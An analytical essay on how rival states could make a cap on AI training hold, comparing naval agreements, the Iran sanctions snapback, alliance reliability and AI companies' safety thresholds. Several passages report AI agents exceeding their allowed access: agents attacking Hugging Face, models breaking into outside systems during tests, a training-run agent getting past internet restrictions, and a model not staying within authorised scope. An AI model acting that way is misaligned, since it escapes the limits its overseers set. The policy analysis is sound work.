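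In October 2015 the United States sent the destroyer USS Lassen through waters that China claims around its artificial islands, and American officials said regular patrols would follow. The new rules had not made Washington give up its legal position, which Pedrozo had feared they would, but they had not brought the two countries' positions closer. According to Marine Link, US military officials said the agreements had helped prevent a repeat of the most serious incidents of 2013 and 2014. This is weak evidence, because little more than a year had passed and the officials were judging their own side's agreements.

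| Agreement | What it provides | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet, 1972 | Rules of conduct, notices, yearly review | Rights in disputed territorial waters |
| US-China, 1998 | Meetings on maritime safety | Rules for an encounter or for a crisis after one |
| Pacific code, 2014 | Speeds, distances, radio language | Legal duties, or who may sail where |
| US-China memoranda, 2014 | Notices of major activities, rules of behaviour | Whether China may restrict foreign forces in its economic zone |

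### Where the comparison with AI works

The repeated game described earlier helps explain why the 1972 promise lasted. A navy gains almost nothing by flying low over a carrier. If the payoff from that breach is 3.2 instead of 5, the minimum weight a state must give to the next period falls from 0.5 to about 0.09, so even a very short-sighted government would comply. In the takeoff case, the required weight rose to about 0.89.

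The agreement also did not require either navy to give up ships, and it let the Soviet Union continue its rapid warship building. A cap on AI training would be like asking both navies to stop building ships when each had to trust the other's account of what was in its shipyards.

An AI incident notice is much closer to the 1972 rules. Paul Triolo suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger for a notice could be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The victim would see that something was wrong, and the state that sent the notice could keep developing AI at full speed.

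But a captain whose ship has nearly hit a Soviet frigate can tell which navy the other ship belongs to, whereas OpenAI needed four days after the Hugging Face disclosure to trace the attack to its own agents. A government could not have sent an accurate notice before then. Pedrozo's point about cargo ships also applies to AI. Private companies build and run most frontier AI, so an agreement that covered only the two armed forces would have missed the Hugging Face attack.

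States also give up less under rules for autonomous weapons and cyberattacks than under a pause. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals that Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published in September 2026. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and he wants a military hotline for AI incidents.

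Their fear is similar to the one behind the ban on simulated attacks, that one side will mistake an accident or a feint for the start of a war. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered it. The rule is harder to check than the one at sea because the victim could detect the intrusion but not whether a person had approved it. Jiang also wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they do not use the same words for different levels of autonomy. The navies' list of signals dealt with a simpler version of that problem.

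Notices of large training runs resemble the three to five days' warning of dangerous exercises, but they also reveal a developer's progress. A warning of a missile test only has to identify the area ships should avoid, without explaining how the missile works.

| AI measure | Could the other side see a breach? | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an AI incident | Often, if it suffers the harm | Admitting a failure |
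| Human approval of attacks on nuclear command systems | It could detect the attack, but not who approved it | Slower military decisions |
| Notice of large training runs | Only with monitoring of data centres | Revealing progress to a rival |
| Cap on training | Only with close monitoring of data centres | Giving up capability, and perhaps the lead |

War on the Rocks classes the 2026 dialogue and channel, like the 1972 agreement, as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their strength. It argues that great powers are unlikely to accept AI arms control soon, because cheating is hard to detect and nobody knows how large the military advantages of AI will be. Confidence-building has weaknesses too. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its forces that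 the Vienna Document, a European agreement, called for. Talks can also become an end in themselves. But once two rivals have agreed on normal behaviour, a departure from it can serve as an early warning.

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), in Foreign Affairs, proposes cooperation that would require even less of the two countries. Knight and Singer's precedent is the American scientists who, during the Cold War, shared with the Soviet Union ways to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They say that either country's models could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid anywhere, and they consider Chinese models especially easy to misuse. In US government tests, common tricks for getting round safety controls worked 94% of the time on DeepSeek's models and 8% of the time on similar American ones.

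Knight and Singer want the two countries to discuss their methods of looking for dangers but not their findings. Experts could compare how they organise red teams, which attack a model to expose its weaknesses, without revealing which attacks work. They could discuss filters on a deployed model's output, but not methods that require access to its inner workings. None of this would mean slowing innovation. Knight and Singer also want researchers close to both governments to take part, and think Britain's AI Security Institute could keep the discussion going when relations are bad.

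Both governments could probably accept this, for much the same reason that both navies accepted the 1972 rules. But it would do little to help A and B know when the other's AI has reached their trigger. Each would learn how the other tests its models, but the trigger depends on the test results, which Knight and Singer would let each side keep private.

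## What happened when the conditions of earlier promises were met

Each navy gave up almost nothing by keeping the 1972 rules. A could lose its lead by keeping a cap on training, so better evidence of whether it would honour the cap comes from promises that required a large sacrifice when they came due. Governments have had to decide whether to keep such promises several times since the 1930s, and two AI companies had to in 2026.

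### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal promised Iran relief from United Nations sanctions, but Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke its commitments, without Russia or China being able to veto the move. Security Council Resolution 2231 provided one, which diplomats called the snapback. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains.

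The United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it argued that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal gave "the United States" by name a "fixed right" to start the process. It said that leaving the deal, which was only a political arrangement, could not change a binding resolution. Most members of the Council, including America's European allies, replied that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. The Council never voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. The United States declared the sanctions restored that September, but almost every other government carried on as before. Iran had openly exceeded the deal's limits on enriched uranium since 2019, so few doubted that it was in breach, and the dispute was over who had the right to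 declare it.

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal and had a much stronger claim, but they waited years to use it. They started the deal's disputes procedure in January 2020, which press reports widely took as an attempt to save the agreement, according to the reference site The Procedure of the UN Security Council. They did not notify the Council until 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

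The power to restore the sanctions was also about to expire, on 18 October. The three governments had offered to extend it by up to six months (Cyprus Mail, *Europeans launch UN sanctions process on Iran*, 2025) if Iran made its nuclear programme more transparent (Davenport, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, 2025), but the talks failed. Because the process took 30 days, the governments had to notify the Council by about 18 September or lose the power. In the letter from the E3 (2025), as the three call themselves, each government gave notice "acting individually", so Iran could not stop the process by winning over one of them.

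The clause then worked as its drafters intended. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, by the Jewish Virtual Library's count. The library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) reports that a week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese plan to put off the decision until April 2026. Six older resolutions came back into force at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to a joint statement on the German Federal Foreign Office's website, although Russia and China, both permanent members, had opposed this.

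Russia and China could still refuse to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran. Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right to invoke the snapback clause by breaking the deal themselves, and both countries blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Both hold that the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025.

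The dispute stopped enforcement work. The sanctions committee had no chair and could do nothing, and in April 2026 Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to report on violations. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that on 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate, although eleven of fifteen members voted for it. Britain's ambassador said the veto did not affect the sanctions, which still bound every member state. She may be right legally, but nobody now reports violations to the Council.

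The drafters had ensured that a veto could not block the return of the sanctions, but it could still block the appointment of the people who would monitor them. A and B would make the same mistake if their cap took effect automatically but each side had to approve the other's inspectors. A could then accept the cap and reject every inspector.

The response also made it harder to see what Iran was doing. Iran said it would suspend an arrangement of 9 September for resuming cooperation with inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). Inspectors had already been unable to check Iran's stockpile since the June attacks. They put it at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). In September 2026 the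 International Atomic Energy Agency's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Council members still disagreed about whether their last response was in force.

### The escalator clause

In the London Naval Treaty of 1936, the United States, Britain and France limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The treaty, reprinted in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, also barred them from acquiring larger ships from anyone else. But Japan had walked out of the conference and Italy had not signed, which an American statement to the Senate, archived on ibiblio, called regrettable. Two likely enemies were therefore free to build what they liked, and the three signatories included conditions that would release them from the limits.

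The 14-inch limit on guns was to rise to 16 inches if any power that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had not accepted the lower limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, as everyone could see, and the limit rose. The United States then fitted 16-inch guns to its North Carolina class. Britain needed ships quickly and kept the 14-inch guns it had already designed.

The condition on ship size became known as the escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, each signatory could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. It had to tell the others what it planned and why, and they would consult to keep the departures small. Another article covered other changes of circumstance, but a signatory could not use it merely because another signatory was building many ships within the limits, according to the official text in Papers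 Past, a New Zealand archive.

Governments found it much harder to establish the size of a foreign battleship than whether a state had signed a treaty. Navy General Board, a naval history site, says accusations of cheating in this period needed solid evidence, which was unavailable. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan for an assurance that it was not building ships over the limits. Japan declined, and they treated the refusal as enough reason to act. They gave notice at the end of March and agreed on a new ceiling of 45,000 tons on 30 June.

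They were right to be suspicious, but they underestimated Japan. It had laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937, nearly eight months before the new ceiling. The finished ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The United States used the higher ceiling for its Iowa class, which it ordered in 1939. The treaty ceased to matter when war broke out in Europe that September.

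The three signatories loosened the agreement in an orderly way. None of them left, and each knew what the others intended to build. But the clause let them do what they already wanted. A state can honour a condition that frees it to arm much more easily than one that requires it to stop, so the episode is little evidence of whether A would accept a cap.

The case suggests how states can act on a trigger they cannot observe. The three governments had no proof, so they asked Japan a question that an innocent government would have lost little by answering, and treated its silence as evidence that it had broken the limits. A and B could do the same with an outsider suspected of a secret training run, or with each other. The method works less well when an innocent state also has reasons to keep quiet, as any state protecting its AI research would.

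### Ukraine's request under the Vienna Document

In the Vienna Document, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and Ukraine, agreed to consult one another about "unusual and unscheduled" military activity outside their forces' normal locations. A state concerned about such activity may ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply does not resolve the concern, the state that asked can call a meeting with the other state, and then one with all members.

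| February 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11th | Ukraine asks Russia for the purpose, location, end date and composition of the forces near its border |
| 13th | After 48 hours without an answer, Ukraine asks for a meeting with Russia and all the other members |
| 15th | Russia says it will not attend, because it has no activity that it needs to report |
| 18th | The members meet for just over two hours |
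| 24th | Russia invades Ukraine |

Ukraine's request closely followed the text of the Vienna Document, as Kyiv Post's *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE* shows. Russia sent a letter after the deadline, and Ukraine rejected it as late and empty, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne. Russia's foreign ministry denied that the condition had been met, as reported in Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. The American ambassador told the joint OSCE meeting on 18 February that Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January, according to the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022).

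The trigger was plainly visible, and Ukraine got a meeting of the whole membership within a week of its request. The procedure could go no further because the members had promised only to explain themselves and to meet, not to withdraw troops. Russia did not keep even those promises.

Russia's refusal did not reveal its plans either. Ukraine had used the same procedure in April 2021, and Russia never followed the recommendations from that month's joint meeting, according to Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*. Russia did not invade that spring, so in February 2022 other governments had one earlier example of it disregarding the procedure without going to war.

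Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced such a deadline for the incident channel between them. With one, both sides would at least know when to stop waiting for a reply and move on to something else.

### How often allies fight

These cases are few, and each is famous partly because something went wrong. Alliances offer a larger sample. In a defence pact, a state promises to fight if someone attacks its ally, and researchers have counted how often states kept that promise.

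Studies from the 1980s found that states honored their alliances only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, attributed this low figure mainly to how the studies counted. Many treaties apply only to a named enemy or region, and some promise neutrality or consultation rather than fighting. A state that stays out of a war its treaty does not cover has not broken its promise. Leeds and colleagues read each treaty's terms, counted only the wars that activated them, and found that states had done what they promised 74.5% of the time.

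Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in "Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War", applied the same approach to a longer period and found a lower rate of fulfilled commitments. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research establishment, compares the two studies.

| Study | Period | Share of promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky; Siverson and King (1980s) | Mostly before 1945 | 27% and 23% |
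| Leeds and colleagues | 1816 to 1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all pacts | 1816 to 2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816 to 2003 | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1945 to 2003 | 14% |

The low figures come mainly from the years after 1945. Storm counts 59 cases from before 1945 and 43 from afterwards in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data. States kept their promises in 41% of all 102 cases, which works out to 42, and in 14% of the later cases, which works out to six. That leaves 36 of the 59 earlier cases, or 61%.

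One reason may be the coding, which counts an ally as having fought only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. In 1958 China shelled islands held by Taiwan, which had a defence treaty with the United States. Washington sent Taiwan missiles that helped it win the air battles. It also helped supply ships reach the islands and made plans to use nuclear weapons. China declared a ceasefire, and Taiwan kept the islands. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann record the American promise as broken, but the treaty had only committed each side to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", which Washington arguably did.

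Some of the cases are also connected, as Storm's list includes the Arab League seven times, each time as a broken promise. Leaving it out would raise the later rate of kept promises only to about one in six, so it explains a small part of the fall. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) used updated data and several coding rules and concluded that states honoured about two thirds of the alliances that war invoked over two centuries. They too found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances of several states, and traced it to a small number of closely related cases.

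The deeper problem is that wars don't test alliances at random, because attackers prefer victims whose allies will probably stay at home. Suppose there are 80 firm alliances, whose members would fight 95% of the time, and 20 doubtful ones, whose members would fight 30% of the time. If attackers challenge 5% of the firm alliances and half of the doubtful ones, wars will test four firm alliances and ten doubtful ones. Allies will fight in 6.8 of those 14 cases on average, or about 49%. If wars tested all 100 alliances, allies would fight in 82% of cases.

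Only 19% of the defence alliances active after 1945 appear in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's cases, compared with 53% in the earlier period. None of the cases tests a NATO promise to defend a European member. NATO's mutual defence clause has been invoked once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that does not count because the attackers were not a state. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like dependable allies partly because they are in peaceful regions where nobody calls on their promises.

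This bias matters less for A and B, because nobody picks the moment when AI systems start doing half of the research in order to exploit a weak promise. To that extent, the alliance rates are too pessimistic for A and B. But allies usually want the same side to win, while A's cap would help a rival.

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that states kept about 75% of their alliance promises. States were more likely to break a treaty if their power, or the way they made policy, had changed since they signed it. A takeoff would change power more than anything these alliances went through.

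### What AI companies did at their own thresholds

AI companies made their if-then commitments more recently, but the conditions have come up sooner. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models whenever it could not meet the policy's safety standards for them. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, a change that the AI policy newsletter Transformer covered under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". Under the new version, Anthropic will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026).

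Anthropic changed its promise in February, when it had not announced reaching the point that would have required a pause, so it cannot be said to have broken it. The timing matters because METR later found it plausible that models Anthropic had by July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The old promise was of little use to anyone relying on it in July, because Anthropic had been able to withdraw it.

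The new condition resembles the escalator clause, since both release a party from restraint because of what a competitor is doing. But it offers the least protection when a race is close. If two companies are level and both follow such a rule, neither has to stop, because neither has a significant lead. If one pulls ahead, only that company is bound, and pausing gives up part of the lead that obliged it to pause. Anyone who thinks close races are the most dangerous will find the rule backwards. Anthropic's defenders can answer that if one company paused alone in such a race, the main effect would be to let a less careful company take the lead.

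Anthropic still stopped some work in 2026 after its models broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it said in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026).

OpenAI reached a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level.

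On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical in cyber ability, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stronger controls (Reuters, "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra", August 2026). On 18 August it said it had also stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face", August 2026). Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. Two days later OpenAI began giving customers access but reserved the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

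OpenAI did some things better than it had promised in its framework. It acted on a suspicion, 25 days before it formally declared the threshold met, and it delayed work worth a great deal of money while its competitors kept going. But the halt was partial, since Astra work that met the new controls could continue, and researchers moved most of the lost computing to other models. OpenAI also decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to end the pause. The largest run restarted four days before the formal declaration, so most of the response was over by the time OpenAI said the condition was met.

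OpenAI showed greater restraint in September 2026. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026). Within days it had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised (Reuters, "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026). The models' behaviour prompted both decisions, not a new capability level. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that it would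 judge itself.

### How far companies resemble states

Both companies judged their own thresholds, as a state might. Anthropic's new rule also depends on the position of its rivals, as the 1936 treaty did. The companies differ from states mainly in who can hold them to the rule and who can change it.

| Promise | Who can say the condition is met | Who can change the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Snapback | Any participant in the deal | The Security Council, subject to a veto |
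| Escalator clause | Each signatory, with notice and reasons | All signatories together |
| Vienna Document | Any member state can demand an explanation | All members by consensus |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies | The company | The company |

No outsider could have formally notified anyone that Anthropic was in "significant non-performance", and Anthropic needed nobody's consent to rewrite its pledge. The main consequence was public criticism. Since January 2026, a California statute has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them, and explain any material change. The duty to explain changes is close to the notice that the naval signatories owed each other, although a developer does not have to consult anyone first.

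Anthropic's change doesn't show that governments would drop a treaty as easily. A government that wanted to loosen an agreed cap would have to persuade its partner or openly withdraw, and the partner could respond by racing. Governments do sometimes withdraw, as the United States did from the Iran deal, but two years later Washington could not persuade other governments that it still had rights under the deal.

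OpenAI's pauses may mislead in the other direction, because the company was under pressure that no great power faces. Its agents had attacked another firm in July, a senator had opened an investigation, the Federal Trade Commission was examining the industry, and customers and future shareholders were watching. A government that paused its own laboratories would have no regulator above it. It would also have to weigh the danger that a foreign rival's armed forces would use the time to get ahead, a danger OpenAI could largely leave to others.

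## Ways to make an advance commitment hold and what they cost

Anthropic could rewrite its pledge to pause because nobody else had a say in it. A and B can make their cap harder to drop, but every method takes away some freedom that a government may later want back. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why someone might give up freedom on purpose. One of his examples is the legal "right" of companies to be sued, which helps them borrow because nobody would lend to a company that lenders could not take to court.

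No court can hold state A to its cap, so the two states need other ways to enforce it. If A is ahead when the trigger occurs, it could stall, demand better terms or keep training in secret, and a remedy for stalling may not work against secret training.

### Automatic responses

An automatic response follows from the trigger without a new political decision. The cap would start seven days after A and B's evaluators declared the trigger met. The governments could arrange this by law, with orders to data centres signed beforehand, or through hardware that stops large training runs unless both sides send fresh codes.

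This prevents stalling and leaves little time for A to reopen the terms. It also reduces A's doubt about whether B will pause. In the earlier game, A paused only if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to pause too. If B's pause no longer depends on what B's leaders want at the time, A only has to trust the mechanism.

States have usually refused to bind themselves this way when the stakes were high. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 commits each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary" after an attack, because American senators would not accept an automatic duty to go to war. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions Biden and Xi's 2024 declaration on human control of nuclear weapons. False alarms are the main reason for caution. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of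 American missiles and correctly judged it false. An automatic launch in response would have started a nuclear war.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a fear of "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can step in. An automatic cap on training carries little of this danger because it slows both sides down. A mistaken cap also does far less harm, and governments can lift it. Automatic punishment would be much riskier. If B resumed training or attacked A's data centres whenever a monitoring signal went missing, a broken cable could end the agreement. A and B could therefore automate the cap and leave decisions about punishment to people.

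Needless caps still cost something, about 54 days a year in the earlier example of monthly tests. Automation is worth that cost if leaders would otherwise ignore too many real alarms. Let *r* be the chance that an alarm is real, *h* the chance that leaders left to decide would act on a real one, and *s* the share of false alarms they would recognise. Let H be the harm from ignoring a real alarm and K the cost of a needless cap. Automation does better when

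*r*(1 − *h*)H > (1 − *r*)*s*K.

The table shows how many times worse an ignored alarm must be than a needless cap for automation to do better, assuming that leaders would recognise 80% of false alarms.

| Quality of the alarm | Leaders would act on 50% of real alarms | Leaders would act on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One test, about half of alarms real | 1.6 times | 8 times |
| Two independent tests, 94% of alarms real | 0.1 times | 0.5 times |

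With two good tests, automation is the better choice even if ignoring a real alarm does only half as much harm as a needless cap. With one test, the better choice depends on how much each side trusts the other's leaders. The table leaves out crossings that the tests miss, which neither a machine nor a leader would act on.

Events that nobody foresaw are harder to allow for. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises RAND ran in 2025 in which players acting as senior American officials faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, if China was responsible, but wanted China's help at once if an AI system was acting on its own. They could not do both, so a response chosen before anyone knew the cause might have been the wrong one. In every run, some players also thought the country would need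 new AI to defend itself, which an automatic cap on training could have prevented it from building.

The players looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A and B could apply the same test when choosing what to automate. A two-week freeze on new training runs suits more situations than a 90-day cap and is easier to undo.

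Automation also makes measurements matter more, which gives A's companies more reason to reclassify their research and B more reason to pressure the evaluators.

### A default that leaders can stop

A and B could instead let the cap begin on the seventh day unless their leaders stop it by the fifth. This reverses the veto, as the Iran snapback did, and it again matters who can block the cap. If A can block it alone, it will do so whenever the cap hurts its interests. Requiring both states to agree to block it would force A to persuade B and make A's reluctance public.

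Joint cancellation would remove some false alarms. Cancelling two thirds of them would cut the time spent under needless caps from 54 days a year to 18. But when A is ahead, a cap hurts A more than B, so B may ask for something in return for cancelling even an obvious mistake. A panel from outside both countries could instead cancel caps, but only those based on measurement errors. Its members would come under heavy pressure during those five days, and the two governments would have to choose people whom both would still trust.

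### Small steps

Schelling also suggested a method for partners who don't trust each other. If two people each promise a large gift to charity on condition that the other gives too, either may cheat. If they split the gifts into many small ones, each can test the other by risking only a small gift before giving more.

A and B could cut their training by a ninth at a time and check each cut before making the next. If each check took ten days, the full cap would take effect only after 90 days, which is as long as the cap was meant to last. Three cuts with a week for each check would take 21 days, but A would risk a third of its training capacity at each step. Faster checks would help more than smaller steps, which add to the delay.

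Small steps therefore work best before the trigger. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. These cuts needed no treaty, but the weapons had lost much of their value as the Cold War ended. The two governments did not agree on any inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

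Some early steps carry strategic risks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns against sharing technical methods, because a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. It describes discussions of risk-management frameworks as less likely to help Chinese developers. Faster progress would also make every later step riskier, so states can build trust with the least risk while they still doubt that a takeoff is coming.

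### Deposits and rewards

Neither state has to trust the other if a third party holds something valuable. In January 1981 the United States and Iran, which had no diplomatic relations, used Algeria as an intermediary to end the hostage crisis. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank controlled at the Bank of England. The money was released only after Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. That was a single exchange lasting hours, whereas a cap has to hold every day for months.

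A deposit reduces the gain from cheating. In the earlier repeated game, where cooperation earned 3 a period, a government that gave the next period a weight of 0.63 would cheat once a takeoff raised the one-off reward to 20. It would comply if cheating meant forfeiting a deposit of about 13.6, which is more than it would earn from four periods of cooperation.

The deposit needs to be much larger if a cheater that wins outright could take it back. In the earlier breakout example, with a prize of 30 a period and no monitors, a deposit worth 15 a period is enough if A loses it either way. If a victorious A could recover it, the deposit would need to be worth 37.5 a period. Money could be taken back this way, and so could a data centre in a small country that A could threaten. If the deposit is computing capacity, its holder would also have to protect models from theft, and A's armed forces might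 need that capacity in a war.

Rewards make it worth more to keep the agreement. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists transparency and technology-sharing among the inducements that could make a rival prefer the present situation to an attack. In the example, B would have to pay A about 5 every period to make it comply, which is more than the 2 that B gains by cooperating instead of racing. Rewards can work when the temptation to break the agreement is small, but they can't replace inspections or a deposit when it is large. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a model of the United States and China, illustrates the problem. In a single round, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each state still does best by sabotaging the other.

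Rewards can also change the balance of power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that Washington should reject any deal in which China gets advanced chips in return for stronger safety measures. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, recommends ensuring that American resources do not aid China's AI development. These critics might object less to medicines or cheap energy that AI helped to develop, which would give B's citizens a share of the gains without giving its armed forces more computing power. B might still doubt that the rewards would continue once A no longer needed B's agreement.

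### Escape clauses

Deposits and automatic caps make an agreement rigid, and a government under enough pressure may abandon a rigid agreement. Trade treaties deal with this through escape clauses, which let a government raise a tariff temporarily when imports suddenly hurt a domestic industry. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models such treaties and finds that escape clauses make cooperation more durable, provided that a government accepts a penalty agreed beforehand for using them. Governments use the clause all the time if the penalty is too small, and break the agreement instead if it is too large. Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make states more willing to sign, because they know that the division of the gains can change.

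With the same numbers, the range of workable fees can be narrow. Suppose cheating usually earns 5 and only rarely 20, and a state may exceed the cap for one period if it pays a fee, after which cooperation resumes. In an ordinary period, exceeding the cap earns 2 more than complying, so a fee above 2 discourages casual use. When cheating would earn 20, the state will pay the fee rather than destroy the agreement if the fee is below about 3.4, the value to it of future cooperation. At a lower weight on the future, such as 0.5, no fee meets both conditions.

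Governments also can't see how much pressure other governments are under. Bagwell and Staiger's *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (2004) studies trade agreements in which each government alone knows how much pressure it faces and no outsider can enforce the terms. Every government then has a reason to claim an emergency. World Trade Organization rules limit this abuse by making a member wait at least two years, and at least as long as the earlier protection lasted, before it protects the same product again. A and B could allow each state one suspension every five years.

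But a tariff rarely changes which country is stronger, while one month of unrestricted training during a takeoff might. A would also most want to escape the cap in the situation it was designed for. A safer clause would permit training only for a particular use. For instance, if a cyberattack made new defensive AI necessary, the two states could let a joint team train it at an inspected site. That would meet the need the RAND players identified, though agreeing on which models count as defensive would take work.

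### Laws and public promises

A new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promise, but domestic law makes the promise harder to drop. An American statute could require data centres to follow the cap, and companies that had invested in complying might then defend it. Vaynman and Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think companies would follow common standards for military AI if doing so won them government contracts or kept them in profitable markets. The same incentives might persuade some of them to support a cap.

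Legislatures can undo their own commitments, though. In 2011 the US Congress passed automatic spending cuts that were meant to be unpleasant enough to force a budget deal. No deal came, the cuts began in March 2013, and Congress relaxed the spending limits four times over the next six years. Law also binds the United States more tightly than China, because American courts can order the government to obey a statute, while Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

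Leaders can also stake their reputations on a commitment. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which leaders suffer "audience costs" if they back down after a public confrontation. These costs grow as the confrontation continues, so a leader who doesn't back down shows real resolve. Tomz tested the idea in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by describing a foreign invasion to Americans. They disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the start.

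Later experiments give less reason to rely on a promised cap. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Levendusky and Horowitz found that a president could avoid much of the disapproval by saying that new information had changed the situation. Measurements of AI progress are so uncertain that a leader will always have some new information to cite. In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Chaudoin studied broken trade agreements, which resemble a cap more closely than threats of war do. People who already had firm views on trade cared little that the president had broken a promise. If Americans have firm views about beating China, they may punish a leader for keeping the cap.

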